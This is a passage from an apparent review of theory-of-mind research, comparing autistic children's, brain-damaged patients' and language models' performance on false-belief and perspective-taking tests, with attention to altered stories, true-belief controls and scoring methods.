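Psychologists have offered several explanations for autistic children's uneven performance on the two kinds of test. Some autistic children may have a specific difficulty representing beliefs. Alternatively, they may understand beliefs but find it hard to suppress their own knowledge, as a false-belief test requires. They may struggle with the language of the test. Or their success on visual tasks may be misleading, because they solve those tasks with spatial skills that don't help with questions about belief. More than one of these explanations can be true, but each predicts different results for a child with the difficulty it describes.

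| Explanation | Standard false-belief test | False-photograph test | Belief test in which the child doesn't know the truth | Level 2 visual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficulty representing beliefs | Fails | Passes | Fails | Disputed |
| Difficulty suppressing own knowledge | Fails | Fails | Passes | Fails if own view competes |
| Difficulty with language | Fails | Fails if the wording is as hard | Passes if the test needs few words | Passes if the test needs few words |
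| Spatial work-around | No help | No help | No help | Passes if good at mental rotation |

The false-photograph test, introduced by Debbie Zaitchik in 1990, distinguishes the first two. *1985 paper on the theory of mind* (Saxe, 2008) describes a version in which Sally photographs a ball in her basket before Anne moves it, and the child has to say where the ball will be in the picture. As with Omar's photograph of the card, the child must remember the first location and set aside the real one, but need not think about anyone's mind.

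Two 1992 studies of separate groups of autistic children found that the children passed the photograph test and failed the belief test. General trouble with memory or impulse control cannot explain that result, since it should have affected both tests. Language is not a good explanation either, because the two tests can be worded almost identically. *Common brain areas engaged in false belief reasoning and visual perspective taking* (Schurz, Aichhorn and colleagues, 2013) reprints a pair of stories in which Julia either sees an ice cream van or photographs it before it drives somewhere else. The reader then completes a sentence about where she will look for the van or where it is in her picture.

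Unlike a belief test, the photograph test doesn't involve a representation that is wrong. If Sally photographs a ball in a basket and the ball is then moved, her photograph is out of date, but it correctly shows where the ball was when she took the picture. Her false belief is about where the ball is now. A false-sign story is a closer match to the belief test. In an example from Schurz and colleagues, a sign points along a path to a monastery until children turn it towards a golf course, and the reader has to say where the monastery is according to the sign. The sign has no mind, but like Sally it is wrong about the present. An autistic child who passed the photograph test but failed both the sign and belief tests would have trouble with misrepresentation in general, not only with beliefs.

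Language may still account for part of the difficulty. In Hamilton and colleagues' 2009 study, vocabulary predicted theory-of-mind scores (p = .003), but the autistic children still scored lower than the other children when the analysis controlled for vocabulary (p = .001). A vocabulary test doesn't measure grammar, which children also need to follow a story about what someone thinks. To show how much of the difference language explains, a study would need to match the groups on grammar as well.

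The belief explanation also has a weakness, because its supporters disagree about what it predicts for Level 2 visual tasks. The table therefore marks that entry as disputed. Baron-Cohen's 1988 argument implied that autistic children should pass these tasks. Hamilton and colleagues, who include Uta Frith, one of the theory's originators, expected them to fail, because the child must keep Susan's view separate from the way things are. If the theory can accommodate both results, neither would support it much. Baron-Cohen did commit to a prediction in 1995, by proposing that a single mechanism for detecting where eyes are directed handles both levels and is intact in autism. The 2009 result counts against that proposal if one accepts the comparison with children who were equally good at mental rotation.

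### Evidence from brain damage and brain imaging

Studies of adults with brain damage show that suppressing one's own knowledge and inferring someone else's belief are separate abilities. *Assessing the integrity of the cognitive processes involved in belief reasoning* (Biervoye, Meert and colleagues, 2018) describes two video tasks that place different demands on these abilities. In both, a man hides a green object in one of two boxes while a woman watches, and something changes after she leaves.

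In the "reality-known" task, the viewer sees the man move the object to the other box and has to point to the box that the woman will open first. To do this, the viewer must set aside their own knowledge of where the object is. In the "reality-unknown" task, the camera angle hides which box the object is in. The man swaps the boxes while the woman is away, and when she comes back she marks the box where she thinks the object is. The viewer has to find the object by realising that she is mistaken and choosing the other box. The viewer doesn't know the real location, so there is no knowledge to suppress, but they must think of the woman's belief without a prompt because the question is only about the object.

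After a stroke damaged his right lateral prefrontal cortex, a patient known as WBA could work out what others believed or wanted only when he did not know the truth or have a conflicting desire himself. Two other patients, KV and IM, had damage to the left temporo-parietal junction, towards the back of the brain, and had the opposite problem. They could say what another person thought when asked directly, but ignored that person's false belief when the question was not about it.

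Biervoye and colleagues then tested 21 more patients with strokes, tumours, dementia and other conditions. Three had difficulty suppressing their own view, and two had difficulty spontaneously inferring another person's. One woman who had had a stroke got 87.5% of the false-belief trials right in the reality-known task but none in the reality-unknown task, although she made no errors on the latter's control trials. Her result alone could reflect difficulty, since healthy adults also found the reality-unknown trials harder (88% correct, compared with 99%). But WBA had difficulty with the task that healthy people find easier, so task difficulty can't explain the whole set of results, and the patients together show the double dissociation that the studies of autism lack.

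A child may therefore fail the Sally-Anne test for either reason, and the result alone doesn't show which. The photograph results make trouble with suppression an unlikely explanation for most autistic children. The patients' results also suggest a limit to Green and colleagues' findings. Participants in that study always knew which question they had to answer, and KV and IM would have passed a test like that. An autistic adult who answers correctly when asked what Kim expects might still not consider Kim's expectation unprompted.

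None of the patients in the 2018 study did a visual perspective-taking task, so we don't know whether they also had difficulty judging what other people see. Brain imaging offers some indirect evidence. Schurz and colleagues pooled 25 studies of false belief and 14 of visual perspective-taking, and found that both activated the left temporo-parietal junction, the precuneus, which has a role in mental imagery, and an area near the part of the left occipital lobe that responds to bodies. The right temporo-parietal junction was active only for false belief. Schurz and colleagues suggest that the left junction handles differences in perspective of any kind, while the right deals with beliefs and desires. In support, they cite an earlier experiment in which false-sign stories activated the left junction as strongly as false-belief stories did, but not the right.

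The overlap is compatible with both a partial dissociation and a partial link, and it does not show which applies to Level 1 or Level 2. There were too few visual studies to analyse the levels separately. All three Level 1 studies showed activity near the shared area in the precuneus, but none of the five Level 2 studies in which participants judged a scene from a character's position did. An area can also be active in two tasks for different reasons, and most of the belief studies used written stories while the visual ones used pictures.

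### Whether autistic people lack a theory of mind at all

In a 2019 review, Gernsbacher and Yergeau rejected the claim behind these explanations, arguing that the idea that autistic people lack a theory of mind has failed empirically. They wrote that some of the original findings did not replicate, that many autistic people pass the tests while people in other groups fail them, and that scores on different theory-of-mind tests often do not correlate. Green and colleagues cite the review for the many studies in which autistic adults did as well as others even on advanced tests, such as the Faux Pas test, in which people read about social situations and explain the characters' behaviour.

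One reply is that the usual tests are too easy to reveal adults' difficulties. Many autistic adults report trouble understanding what others think even though they pass false-belief tests, and a 2023 review by Yeung and colleagues found that the most common tests may produce scores near the maximum in adults. Some studies with advanced tests have found lower scores in autistic groups, but these tests require a lot of reading, so low scores may partly reflect language ability. The task with Kim was meant to be hard enough for adults without requiring so much reading, and it revealed no deficit in reasoning about belief.

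Another reply is that the finding in children has held up. Saxe wrote in 2008 that researchers had replicated the 1985 result many times, and the 2009 study found the difference again after allowing for vocabulary. This supports the claim that a delay is common among autistic children, but the critics are right to reject the claim that autistic people in general lack a theory of mind.

It is harder to tell whether the children who failed in the 1980s would have passed as adults. A 2019 analysis by Rødgaard and colleagues found that differences between autistic and non-autistic people on theory-of-mind measures have shrunk over the years, possibly because clinicians now diagnose autism in a wider range of people. If so, the autistic adults who answered questions about Kim may differ in more than age from the children who watched Sally and Anne. Only studies that follow the same people as they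 grow up can show how many catch up.

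## False-belief stories given to language models with the wording changed

In 2023 Michal Kosinski gave language models the kind of false-belief story that most autistic children had failed in the 1980s. He concluded that theory of mind may have emerged in the models as a by-product of their training. *Evaluating Large Language Models with Psychometrics* (2024) reports that he used 20 unexpected-contents stories and 20 unexpected-transfer stories. Keller and Eisenmann report in *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) that a research assistant who did not know the hypothesis wrote the stories by hand so that no model could have memorised them. By Kosinski's comparison, the best model he tested, OpenAI's GPT-3.5, did about as well as nine-year-old children.

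All the stories in that first version involved a false belief, so a model could have passed by assuming that the character is always wrong. Kosinski's published 2024 version included control trials to rule out simple strategies like this, as Pang, Pang and colleagues note in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?* (2025). In the 2024 version, the newer GPT-4 solved about as many stories as six-year-olds do.

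Kosinski argued that psychologists must either accept that models that pass false-belief tests have theory of mind or doubt that the tests measure it in children.

### Changing what the character can see

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, tested whether GPT-3.5 would still answer correctly after small changes to two of Kosinski's stories. He gave the model a story and the start of a sentence, and recorded the probability it gave each possible ending.

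In the contents story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and cannot see inside. GPT-3.5 gave "chocolate" a probability of 99% as the ending of "She believes that the bag is full of", which is correct. In the transfer story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box. The model gave the basket a probability of 98%, which is also correct.

Ullman then wrote four altered versions of each story in which the character no longer has a reason to make the mistake. The table shows the probability GPT-3.5 still gave to the mistaken answer, which was "chocolate" for Sam and the first container for John or Mark. The last column comes from a second sentence, about what Sam loves eating or where the man will look for the cat.

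| Change to the story | After "believes" or "thinks" | After the second sentence |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95% | 36% |
| Sam cannot read | 98% | 78% |
| A friend has told Sam what is in the bag, and she believes the friend | 97% | 81% |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87% | 63% |
| The cat's containers are transparent | 94% | 90% |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them | 97% | 74% |
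| Mark calls John to say he will move the cat | 97% | 94% |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | 99% | 54% |

Making the bag transparent changes what Sam can see. The question is still about her belief, but the reader must first make a Level 1 judgement, that she can see the popcorn, and then infer that she knows about it. GPT-3.5 completed the sentence about her belief as if the bag were opaque. A model that does this has not used what the character can see, although it might answer correctly if asked about that separately.

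The access rule, that anyone who missed a change will be mistaken about it, also fails in the cat story because the containers are transparent. John was away when Mark moved the cat, but he can see it when he comes back.

Some items are better than others. If Sam cannot read and cannot see into the bag, she has no reason to believe that it contains popcorn either, so neither answer is right. The story with the transparent containers ends with a statement that John doesn't know what happened while he was away, which a reader could take to mean that he hasn't noticed the cat. Ullman reports that the errors persisted when he added that John looks carefully around the room.

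GPT-3.5's answers also depended on details unrelated to the story. Ullman first reported that the model got both sentences wrong in the transparent-bag version, but later traced one of the errors to an accidental double space before "Sam finds the bag". With a single space, the model preferred "popcorn" as the thing Sam loves eating.

Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, looked for the step at which models go wrong with a transparent container. They used 14 stories and sampled 20 answers to each. In one, Anna reads the label "jam" on a transparent container of ice cream and is delighted to have found it, and the model must say which of the two she loves eating. GPT-4 was right 20% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so GPT-4 was systematically choosing the food named on the label.

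The researchers then spelled out one inference at a time:

- Adding that anyone can see inside the container made no difference.
- A sentence stating that Anna looks at the container raised GPT-4's score to 40%.
- Adding that she "recognizes what is inside" raised it to 90%, while GPT-3.5 reached only 54%.

Two further versions tested other explanations for GPT-4's improvement. In one, Anna recognises what the label says, and GPT-4 scored 27%, so the extra words alone had little effect. In the other, she "visualizes" what is inside, and GPT-4 scored 56%, so part of the gain may have come from any mention of her mind.

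Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 often failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it. Keller and Eisenmann interpret the errors as gaps in knowledge of the physical world, since a model that learns only from text has never seen a transparent bag. But explaining the transparency did not help, which counts against their interpretation. GPT-4 needed help inferring what a person knows from what they look at, and that inference is part of theory of mind. The 90% score is also less impressive than it seems, because a sentence stating that Anna recognises the ice cream almost states her belief.

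### Scoring matched stories together

A simpler way to give a character a true belief is to let her watch the move. Suppose a tester writes 20 stories in which Omar moves a card from one of two boxes to the other while Nora is out of the room, and 20 matching stories in which she watches him. The question is always where Nora thinks the card is.

| How the model answers | False-belief stories right | True-belief stories right | Average | Pairs with both right |
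|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always names the original box | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| Always names the current box | 0% | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses as if tossing a coin | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Goes by what Nora saw | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A model that always names the original box will fail the true-belief stories, but its average score across the true-belief and false-belief stories doesn't distinguish it from a model that guesses. The tester should therefore give credit for a pair of stories only if both answers are right.

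Chance on the joint score is ½ × ½, or 25%, which is 5 of the 20 pairs. Favoring one box does not improve on this, because a model that names the original box with probability *p* whatever Nora saw gets a pair right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%. A model that guesses by coin toss would get nine or more of the 20 pairs right only about 4% of the time, so nine is a reasonable minimum for claiming that a model beat chance.

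When researchers publish only the two separate scores, readers can still work out limits for the joint score. It is at most the lower of the two scores and at least their sum minus 100%. For example, a model that scores 90% on one set and 70% on the other must have got between 60% and 70% of the pairs right.

Shapira, Levy and colleagues (2023), in *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, recommended pairing items in this way. They added true-belief versions and Ullman's alterations to Kosinski's stories, for a total of 183 examples. On the transfer stories, GPT-4 got 97.5% of the false-belief answers right, but 0% when the containers were transparent. An older OpenAI model, text-davinci-002, got 66.7% with transparent containers. The samples were small, with only 53 examples across the four kinds of altered transfer story. Still, GPT-4 did better than the older model on the standard story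 and much worse on the transparent-container version, as one would expect if it had learned the standard plot more thoroughly.

Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons for such errors. People seldom write stories in which a character's belief is correct, so models may have learned to predict that the belief will be false. Developers also train newer models to be helpful, so these models may treat every detail in a prompt as important, including a label the character has no reason to trust.

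A true-belief control can show that a model is using a simple rule only if that rule gives the wrong answer on the control. For the contents stories, Shapira and colleagues wrote true-belief versions in which the label is correct, and most of the newer models did well on them. But a model that always repeats the label would get both the true-belief and false-belief versions right, because the character believes the label in both. It would fail the transparent-container version, in which the character can see that the label is wrong.

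In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), Strachan, Albergo and colleagues gave several theory-of-mind tests to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Meta's LLaMA2-70B, 15 times each, and compared the answers with people's. On standard false-belief stories, people and models all scored at or near the maximum, even on new stories. On a test about faux pas, GPT-4 did worse than people. LLaMA2-70B scored higher than people, but a faulty control made it look better than they were.

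In one faux pas story, Lisa tells Jill that Jill's curtains are horrible, and the key question is whether Lisa knew that Jill had just bought them. The right answer is no in every story, as it was for Reed and Peterson's questions about whether Sally knew that the marble had moved. A model that always answers that the speaker did not know would therefore get full marks on the original faux pas test. When Strachan and colleagues varied how likely the speaker was to have known, they found that LLaMA2's advantage was illusory and may have come from a bias towards attributing ignorance.

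GPT-4's low score, by contrast, understated its ability. Nearly all the wrong answers from the two GPT models were that the story did not give enough information. When the researchers asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or did not know, GPT-4 was right every time.

### Forty-one models and 613 people

In 2023, Sean Trott and colleagues published a better-controlled set of stories, with 12 plots in 16 versions each. In one plot, David leaves some wine in the garage, and Marta moves it to the fridge. David is present for the move in half the versions and absent in the others. The last sentence refers either to a thought ("David thinks the wine is in the…") or to an action, such as looking for the wine. The order of the two places also varies, so a model cannot do well by always naming the first or the last.

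In 2023 Trott's team tested a single OpenAI model on these 192 stories. Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, repeated the test with 41 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Some were base models, which developers train only to continue text, and others had further training to follow instructions. For each story, the researchers calculated

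log odds = log P(original place) − log P(current place),

where P is the probability that the model gives to each place as the next word or words. A positive value means that the model favours the original place. If a model takes account of what David saw, its log odds should be lower when he watched the move.

In 14 of the 41 models (34%), the log odds of the original place were reliably lower when the character watched the move. Across all the models, they fell by 1.5 on average, which means the odds fell to a little over a fifth of what they were. The 34% figure partly reflects a strict correction for running 41 tests. A supplementary test of seven larger models needed a milder correction, and all seven showed the effect.

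If the place a model rated more probable is counted as its answer, the models were right 56.4% of the time on average. The best models, versions of OLMo 2 13B from the Allen Institute for AI, were right 74.5% of the time. That means they got both stories right in at least 49% of the matched pairs, above the 25% expected from guessing, so they must have made some use of whether the character saw the move. The 613 people, who each completed one story, were right 82.7% of the time.

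Larger models generally did better. Accuracy rose by about eight percentage points for each tenfold increase in the number of parameters, the values that a model adjusts during training. But OLMo 2 13B, with 13 billion parameters, beat a version with 32 billion. Presenting the stories to the instruction-tuned models as questions instead of unfinished sentences raised average accuracy only slightly, from 59.4% to 62%.

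Trott and colleagues also tested whether patterns in language could explain people's answers. They predicted each answer from a model's log odds, then added whether the character had seen the move. This improved the prediction substantially for every model. People's answers therefore depended on what the character had seen in a way that the models' probabilities did not capture. Even the best model's log odds accounted for only 26% of the variation between stories in people's answers.

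Trott and colleagues conclude that a system can develop some sensitivity to what others know from language alone, but that human sensitivity may well depend on something more, since the models were trained on far more text than any person reads. This argument applies only to models like those in the sample, and they acknowledge that the strongest closed models, which they did not test, might do better.

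### What the word "thinks" does

Both people and models were also more likely to name the original place when the last sentence used "thinks" than when it used a verb of action. For people, "thinks" multiplied the odds of that answer by about 2.8, and the effect was about as large in the typical model. By contrast, what the character had seen affected people's answers more than any model's.

Trott and colleagues suggest that the effect of "thinks" comes from how people use the word. Someone who is sure the wine is in the fridge will usually say that David knows it is there, so "David thinks it is in the fridge" implies that he may be wrong. A model could learn this association from text without working out what David saw.

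If the word "thinks" hints to a model that David is wrong, it should help in false-belief stories and hurt in true-belief stories. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) found this pattern in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, when they gave the same 192 stories to 17 open models, most of them from newer families. The effect of "thinks" on the odds of a right answer differed by a factor of about eight between the two kinds of story. Larger models did better on false-belief stories but worse on true-belief stories.

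The pattern is clearest for OLMo 2, which they tested in four sizes at the end of the main stage of training.

| OLMo 2 model (parameters) | False belief, action wording | False belief, "thinks" | True belief, action wording | True belief, "thinks" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 25% | 29% | 77% | 75% |
| 7 billion | 4% | 56% | 100% | 69% |
| 13 billion | 54% | 94% | 90% | 19% |
| 32 billion | 83% | 98% | 75% | 35% |

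When the question used the word "thinks", the 13-billion-parameter model got 94% of the false-belief stories right but only 19% of the matching true-belief stories. It therefore got both stories right in at most 19% of the pairs, which is worse than guessing, and a test with only false-belief stories would have missed this. With the action wording, which asks where the character will go, the same model got at least 44% of the pairs right. The largest model got about a third of the pairs right with "thinks" and at least 58% with the action wording. For these models, the action wording is a better test of whether they use what the character saw.

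The 13-billion-parameter model's four scores average 64%, about ten points below what Trott and colleagues report for it. The two teams tested the model at different stages of training, with different wording in the action sentences and different ways of calculating word probabilities. Seemingly minor choices of method may therefore matter as much as a large difference in model size.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues also compared models with different kinds of further training. Training to follow instructions improved performance on false-belief stories with the action wording, where base models were weak. Training for reasoning worsened performance on those stories and lowered true-belief scores. Such training teaches a model to write out intermediate steps before it answers, but the researchers measured the probability of the place name directly, which presumably left no room for those steps.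 The result may therefore not hold for reasoning models in ordinary use.

Kouwenhoven and colleagues searched the training data of OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 and found none of the 192 stories, so the models are unlikely to have memorised them. The data could still contain many stories with the same plot as the Sally-Anne test, and a model could learn from these that a character who "thinks" an object is somewhere is usually wrong. The difference in answers between the two wordings appeared during the main stage of training, before any training to follow instructions. The researchers could also shift one model's answers by altering its internal activations based on how they differed between the two wordings.

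Kouwenhoven and colleagues think that the verb and the familiar plot interfere with whatever social reasoning the models can do, and do not conclude that the models have no theory of mind. Something similar may happen in children. On the pragmatic account, children fail true-belief controls because the question makes them suspect a trick. A model might make the same error because the text it learned from reflects how adults use the verb.

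### Whether people make the same errors

Ullman argues that failures on altered stories should outweigh a high average score. He gives the example of a machine that correctly answers 100 questions such as 3 × 7 but fails on 213 × 261. Nobody would average these results and call the machine more than 99% successful at multiplication, because the failure suggests that it memorised the easy answers. Shapira and colleagues go further and write that a model that fails even one theory-of-mind task does not have theory of mind in general.

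If failing these altered stories showed a lack of theory of mind, many adults would lack it too. Strachan and colleagues gave alterations like Ullman's to 757 people and to GPT models. The models did badly, but people also failed on half of the alterations, and Pi and colleagues note that the transparent container was among those people found hard. Ullman assumed his changes would not matter to anyone with a theory of mind, but he did not test people. The alterations also change the physical situation, so it is hard to tell whether a respondent followed the familiar plot or just overlooked that the container was transparent.

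Ullman's comparison with multiplication works only if the altered item requires the same ability as the original and little else. The transparent bag does not clearly meet this condition, because a reader has to notice an unusual bag and ignore a prominent label. A plain true-belief story, in which David watches Marta move the wine, meets it because nothing about the garage or the fridge is unusual. OLMo 2 13B gets 81% of such stories wrong after "thinks", and these errors are hard to attribute to additional demands in the story.

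People also make this error, but much less often. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that adults found the true-belief stories only somewhat harder than the false-belief ones, while the gap in models was far larger. People therefore share some of the models' errors, particularly the general bias that the word "thinks" produces. But they go by what the character saw much more consistently than these models do, which is the ability the test is meant to measure.

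The dispute would not end if a model passed every altered story. Ullman rejects Kosinski's dilemma because he thinks the tests can be valid for children but not for models, which in psychological testing is called a lack of measurement invariance. He argues that we judge what an answer means partly by what we know about the process behind it. For example, it isn't rude to ignore a recorded message that wishes us a nice day. The difficulty with this position is that no test score could then count for much in a model's favour without evidence about how the model reached its answers.

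Pang and colleagues propose a more gradual approach, taken from research on animals and children. Researchers would test other explanations, including learned associations, one at a time and build a case from several kinds of evidence. Ullman warns that each new set of published stories may end up in the training data of later models, so a good score on an old set could reflect familiarity. With open models, researchers can at least search the training data, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues did.

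The tests of Ullman's alterations used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the two studies from 2026 used mostly small or medium-sized open models. None of these studies tested a model released in the second half of 2026, so their error rates do not show how the strongest current systems would do on the same stories.

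## Text batteries that ask one model about perception, knowledge and belief

When a model gets a false-belief story wrong, the answer alone doesn't show whether it misjudged what the character saw or drew the wrong conclusion from it. Reed and Peterson addressed this by giving the same people both visual and belief tasks. Two test batteries do something similar for language models in text, with opposite results. In the 2024 battery, models could usually list who had perceived an event but often failed the questions about belief, which looks like the pattern in autistic children. In the January 2026 battery, models did worst on perception.

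### Who perceived each event

In *Perceptions to Beliefs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) built the older battery from two existing tests, ToMi (2019) and FANToM (2023). ToMi consists of short stories that a program assembles from templates. In one, Ella and Lucas are in the cellar, where the boots are in a cupboard. Lucas leaves, and Ella moves the boots to the pantry. FANToM consists of conversations in which someone leaves for a while and misses part of what the others say. The researchers recorded who perceived each sentence or utterance, and named the annotated versions Percept-ToMi and Percept-FANToM.

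For ToMi, the researchers used 600 story-question pairs, split evenly between true and false beliefs and between first-order and second-order questions. A program called SymbolicToM, which tracks who is in which room, produced the first version of the lists of who perceives what. The researchers checked 50 of them, found two kinds of error and corrected both throughout. For example, the program had listed everyone in the room as perceiving "Olivia loves the skirt", although Olivia had not told anyone. For FANToM, the researchers marked by hand when each person joined and left the conversation. A person joins when she first speaks and leaves with her last goodbye, and the researchers assumed that she heard everything in between.

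Each model did two tasks. In the first, it had to copy out every sentence with the names of the characters who perceived it. In the second, it received the correct list and answered the original questions, such as where Lucas will look for the boots. Because the list showed who perceived what, the model only had to work out what each character knew and believed.

Eight models correctly identified who perceived the information in an average of 78.1% of the sentences on ToMi and 92.6% of the utterances on FANToM. The ToMi average would have been about 88% without two weak models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. Given only the story, the eight models answered 71% of ToMi's true-belief questions correctly but only 50% of the false-belief ones. When they were given the correct perceivers, they answered 83% of the true-belief questions and 52% of the false-belief ones correctly. Jung and colleagues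 conclude that models are good at working out what others perceive but poor at inferring beliefs from it.

A model can do well on these perception items without Level 1 or Level 2 visual perspective-taking, because nothing in a ToMi room blocks a character's view or looks different from another side. The prompt includes the rule that characters perceive everything that happens where they are and nothing that happens elsewhere, so the model only has to keep track of who is where. The closest human equivalent would be asking a child whether Sally was in the room when Anne moved the marble.

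A high average can also hide the errors that matter most. The story about the boots has 12 sentences, and only the last two are about their new location. A model that wrongly listed Lucas as perceiving both would still get 83% of the sentences right. If it then expected him to look in the pantry, that mistake would have come from its earlier error about what he perceived.

### One score per utterance, another per set

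The two FANToM scores are hard to compare because the perception score counts each utterance separately, while the belief score counts whole sets of answers. To get credit for a set, a model must correctly answer five types of question about the same piece of information, including what a character believes about it and who knows it. In FANToM's false-belief conversations, the average set score was 0.7% when models were given only the conversation and 1.5% when they were also given the correct perceivers.

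If a model is right about each utterance 92.6% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all 23 or 24 utterances in a typical conversation right only about one time in six. The true figure for whole conversations is likely to be higher, because real errors probably come in runs. A model that misses someone's goodbye will misjudge everything the others say until that person returns. Even so, the figure could still be far below 92.6%.

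The same arithmetic makes the belief scores look less extreme, because a model that gets each of five independent answers right 43% of the time will get all five right about 1.5% of the time. The scoring explains only part of the gap, since 43% is still far below 92.6%. The models also did badly when the others had told the returning character what she had missed, averaging set scores of 8% from the conversation alone and 10% with the perceivers. The low FANToM scores are therefore poor evidence of a specific difficulty with false belief.

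### Deleting what the character did not perceive

Jung and colleagues also devised PercepToM, a method to help models answer belief questions. The model lists which characters perceive the information in each sentence. A simple program then deletes every sentence that the character in question did not perceive, and the model answers from what is left. On ToMi's false-belief questions, Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose from 28% to 94% and GPT-4 Turbo's from 78% to 100%, but Llama-3's fell from 80% to 74%. GPT-4o's score rose only about one point on these questions, but it rose from 2% to 57% on FANToM's false-belief sets.

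Some of this gain may come from giving the model more steps. When the researchers added only "Let's think step by step" to the prompt, Sonnet got 88% of ToMi's false-belief questions right, although its true-belief score fell from 89% to 61%. To isolate the effect of deletion, they gave five models the correct perceivers and compared their ToMi answers with and without deletion.

| Model | False belief, story alone | False belief, perceivers listed | False belief, unperceived events deleted | True belief, story alone | True belief, perceivers listed | True belief, unperceived events deleted |
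|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 78% | 72% | 99% | 74% | 98% | 89% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | 86% | 99% | 64% | 85% | 66% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 28% | 38% | 99% | 89% | 97% | 99% |
| Llama-3 70B | 80% | 32% | 98% | 45% | 81% | 68% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 60% | 61% | 97% | 74% | 89% | 76% |

The list of perceivers raised all five true-belief scores and lowered three of the false-belief scores, possibly because it made the models more inclined to name the object's current place. This pattern was clearest in Llama-3. Across all eight models, the average of the true-belief and false-belief scores rose from 61% to 68%, so the list helped a little more than the false-belief scores alone would indicate.

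Deletion almost eliminates false-belief errors, but it also makes the questions trivial. Once the program has removed what Lucas missed, the story mentions only one place for the boots. A reader can name that place without thinking about Lucas, because the deletion replaces the step of inferring what he believes from what he saw.

In true-belief stories both places remain after deletion, and GPT-4o was right only 66% of the time. SymbolicToM also changes the question from "Where will Bob look for the celery?" to "Where is the celery?", and with SymbolicToM GPT-4o got every true-belief question right. GPT-4o could therefore follow where the object was. Its errors seem to have come from being asked about a person, much as the OLMo models' errors came from the word "thinks".

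Jung and colleagues attribute the false-belief errors to weak inhibitory control, the ability to suppress irrelevant information. This would make the models resemble the patient WBA, who could work out another person's belief only when he did not know the truth himself. However, deleting the events Lucas missed means the model no longer has to ignore them or work out what follows from his missing them, and either change could explain the improvement.

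The correlations don't show which step causes the errors. Across the eight models, perception scores correlated only weakly or moderately with belief scores, and none of these correlations was significant. Scores with the perceivers supplied correlated more strongly with ordinary belief scores, above 0.6 on FANToM, but those two tasks use the same questions. With eight models, a correlation has to reach about 0.71 to be significant. For ToMi's false-belief questions, the published scores give correlations of about 0.52 with perception and 0.58 with the task that supplies the perceivers, a difference far too small to single out either step.

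### The battery in which perception came last

In *CogToM*, Tong, Yue and colleagues (2026) assembled 46 tasks, mostly adapted from psychology, with 8,513 multiple-choice questions in Chinese and English. They tested 22 models released between July 2023 and late 2025. Every model answered each four-option question five times, with the options in different orders.

The best models got more than 80% right overall, and most scores for emotion, desire and non-literal language were between 80% and 95%. The median score for perception was about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Models did better on belief, but their scores varied widely, and accuracy was about 15% lower on second-order questions than on first-order ones.

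In one belief task, someone moves a cabbage from a handbag to a backpack while another character is away, and a briefcase is a third possible location. The model must predict where each character will look for the cabbage, so it can't pass just by using the access rule or by always naming the first location.

OpenAI's GPT-5.1 scored 62% on the See-Know task, which asks what people know or will do given what they perceived, and 96% on a task about hidden emotions. Children usually learn to link seeing with knowing well before they understand hidden emotions. Tong and colleagues therefore describe a "developmental inversion" in many of the models. They relate it to Moravec's paradox, the roboticist Hans Moravec's observation that skills that are easy for people can be hard for machines, and vice versa.

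The perception category contains only two tasks. The "simple" one has 200 questions. In one example, a die has pictures of a sun, moon, star, cloud, umbrella and snowflake in place of the numbers one to six, and opposite faces add up to seven. The reader sees the sun and must say what Zhang Qiang, who stands opposite, sees. This resembles the cube with coloured sides that Pearson and colleagues counted as a Level 1 task. But a child with a real cube can follow the doll's line of sight, whereas here the reader must convert the sun to a one, subtract it from seven and convert the six to a snowflake. A wrong answer may therefore come from a mistake in these steps rather than a failure to take Zhang Qiang's perspective.

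The other 300 questions describe a square table with an object in each corner and ask how the objects are arranged for people standing on the left, on the right and opposite. In the example, the reader stands at the front and sees a pencil and a mouse in the near row and a water bottle and an apple in the far row. To the person on the left, the near row is the bottle and the pencil. This is a Level 2 task, and the text gives the model its own view, which can conflict with the other person's.

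That competing view may explain why the median was below chance. One of the four options in the example is the reader's own view, and a model that always chose it would get nothing right. Some models made this kind of error on a task about desire, in which they read that they loved cookies and that a girl had enjoyed only broccoli, then chose a food for her. Qwen-7B-Chat was right 5% of the time on this task, far below chance. Only a count of which wrong options the models chose could confirm this explanation for the results in the table.

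The 300 questions about the table are also less varied than they might seem. Tong and colleagues used GPT-5.1 to expand most tasks, but it could not produce new items with the right structure for this one, so they took five examples and used a script to replace the nouns. The one example they print has three questions. If the other four do too, the set contains only 15 different problems, each repeated with 20 sets of objects. A model that fails one version of a problem will probably fail most of the others, so the score is weak evidence of how the model would do on other layouts.

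The prompt also told models to reply with a single letter and no explanation, so a model that reasons in writing could not work through the objects' positions round the table one by one. By contrast, Jung and colleagues asked for the perceivers of every sentence in turn, so giving the answer was itself a kind of written working. Models might do much better on the table task if they could reason first.

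It is also unclear how easy these questions are for people. Tong and colleagues refer to 100% human agreement on the perception tasks, but their own figure for the pictures task is 93.6%. For the table task, they skipped the stage in which two trained annotators independently answered every question, so there is no comparable figure.

### What the See-Know task adds

The See-Know result is harder to dismiss because the task requires no geometry. In the example, Kazuha shows some people a picture and tells them there is treasure under a maple tree. One of them is asleep. Another then leaves, a newcomer arrives, and Kazuha says there is also treasure under a cherry tree. The model must say who will dig under each tree, assuming that anyone who knows about the treasure wants it.

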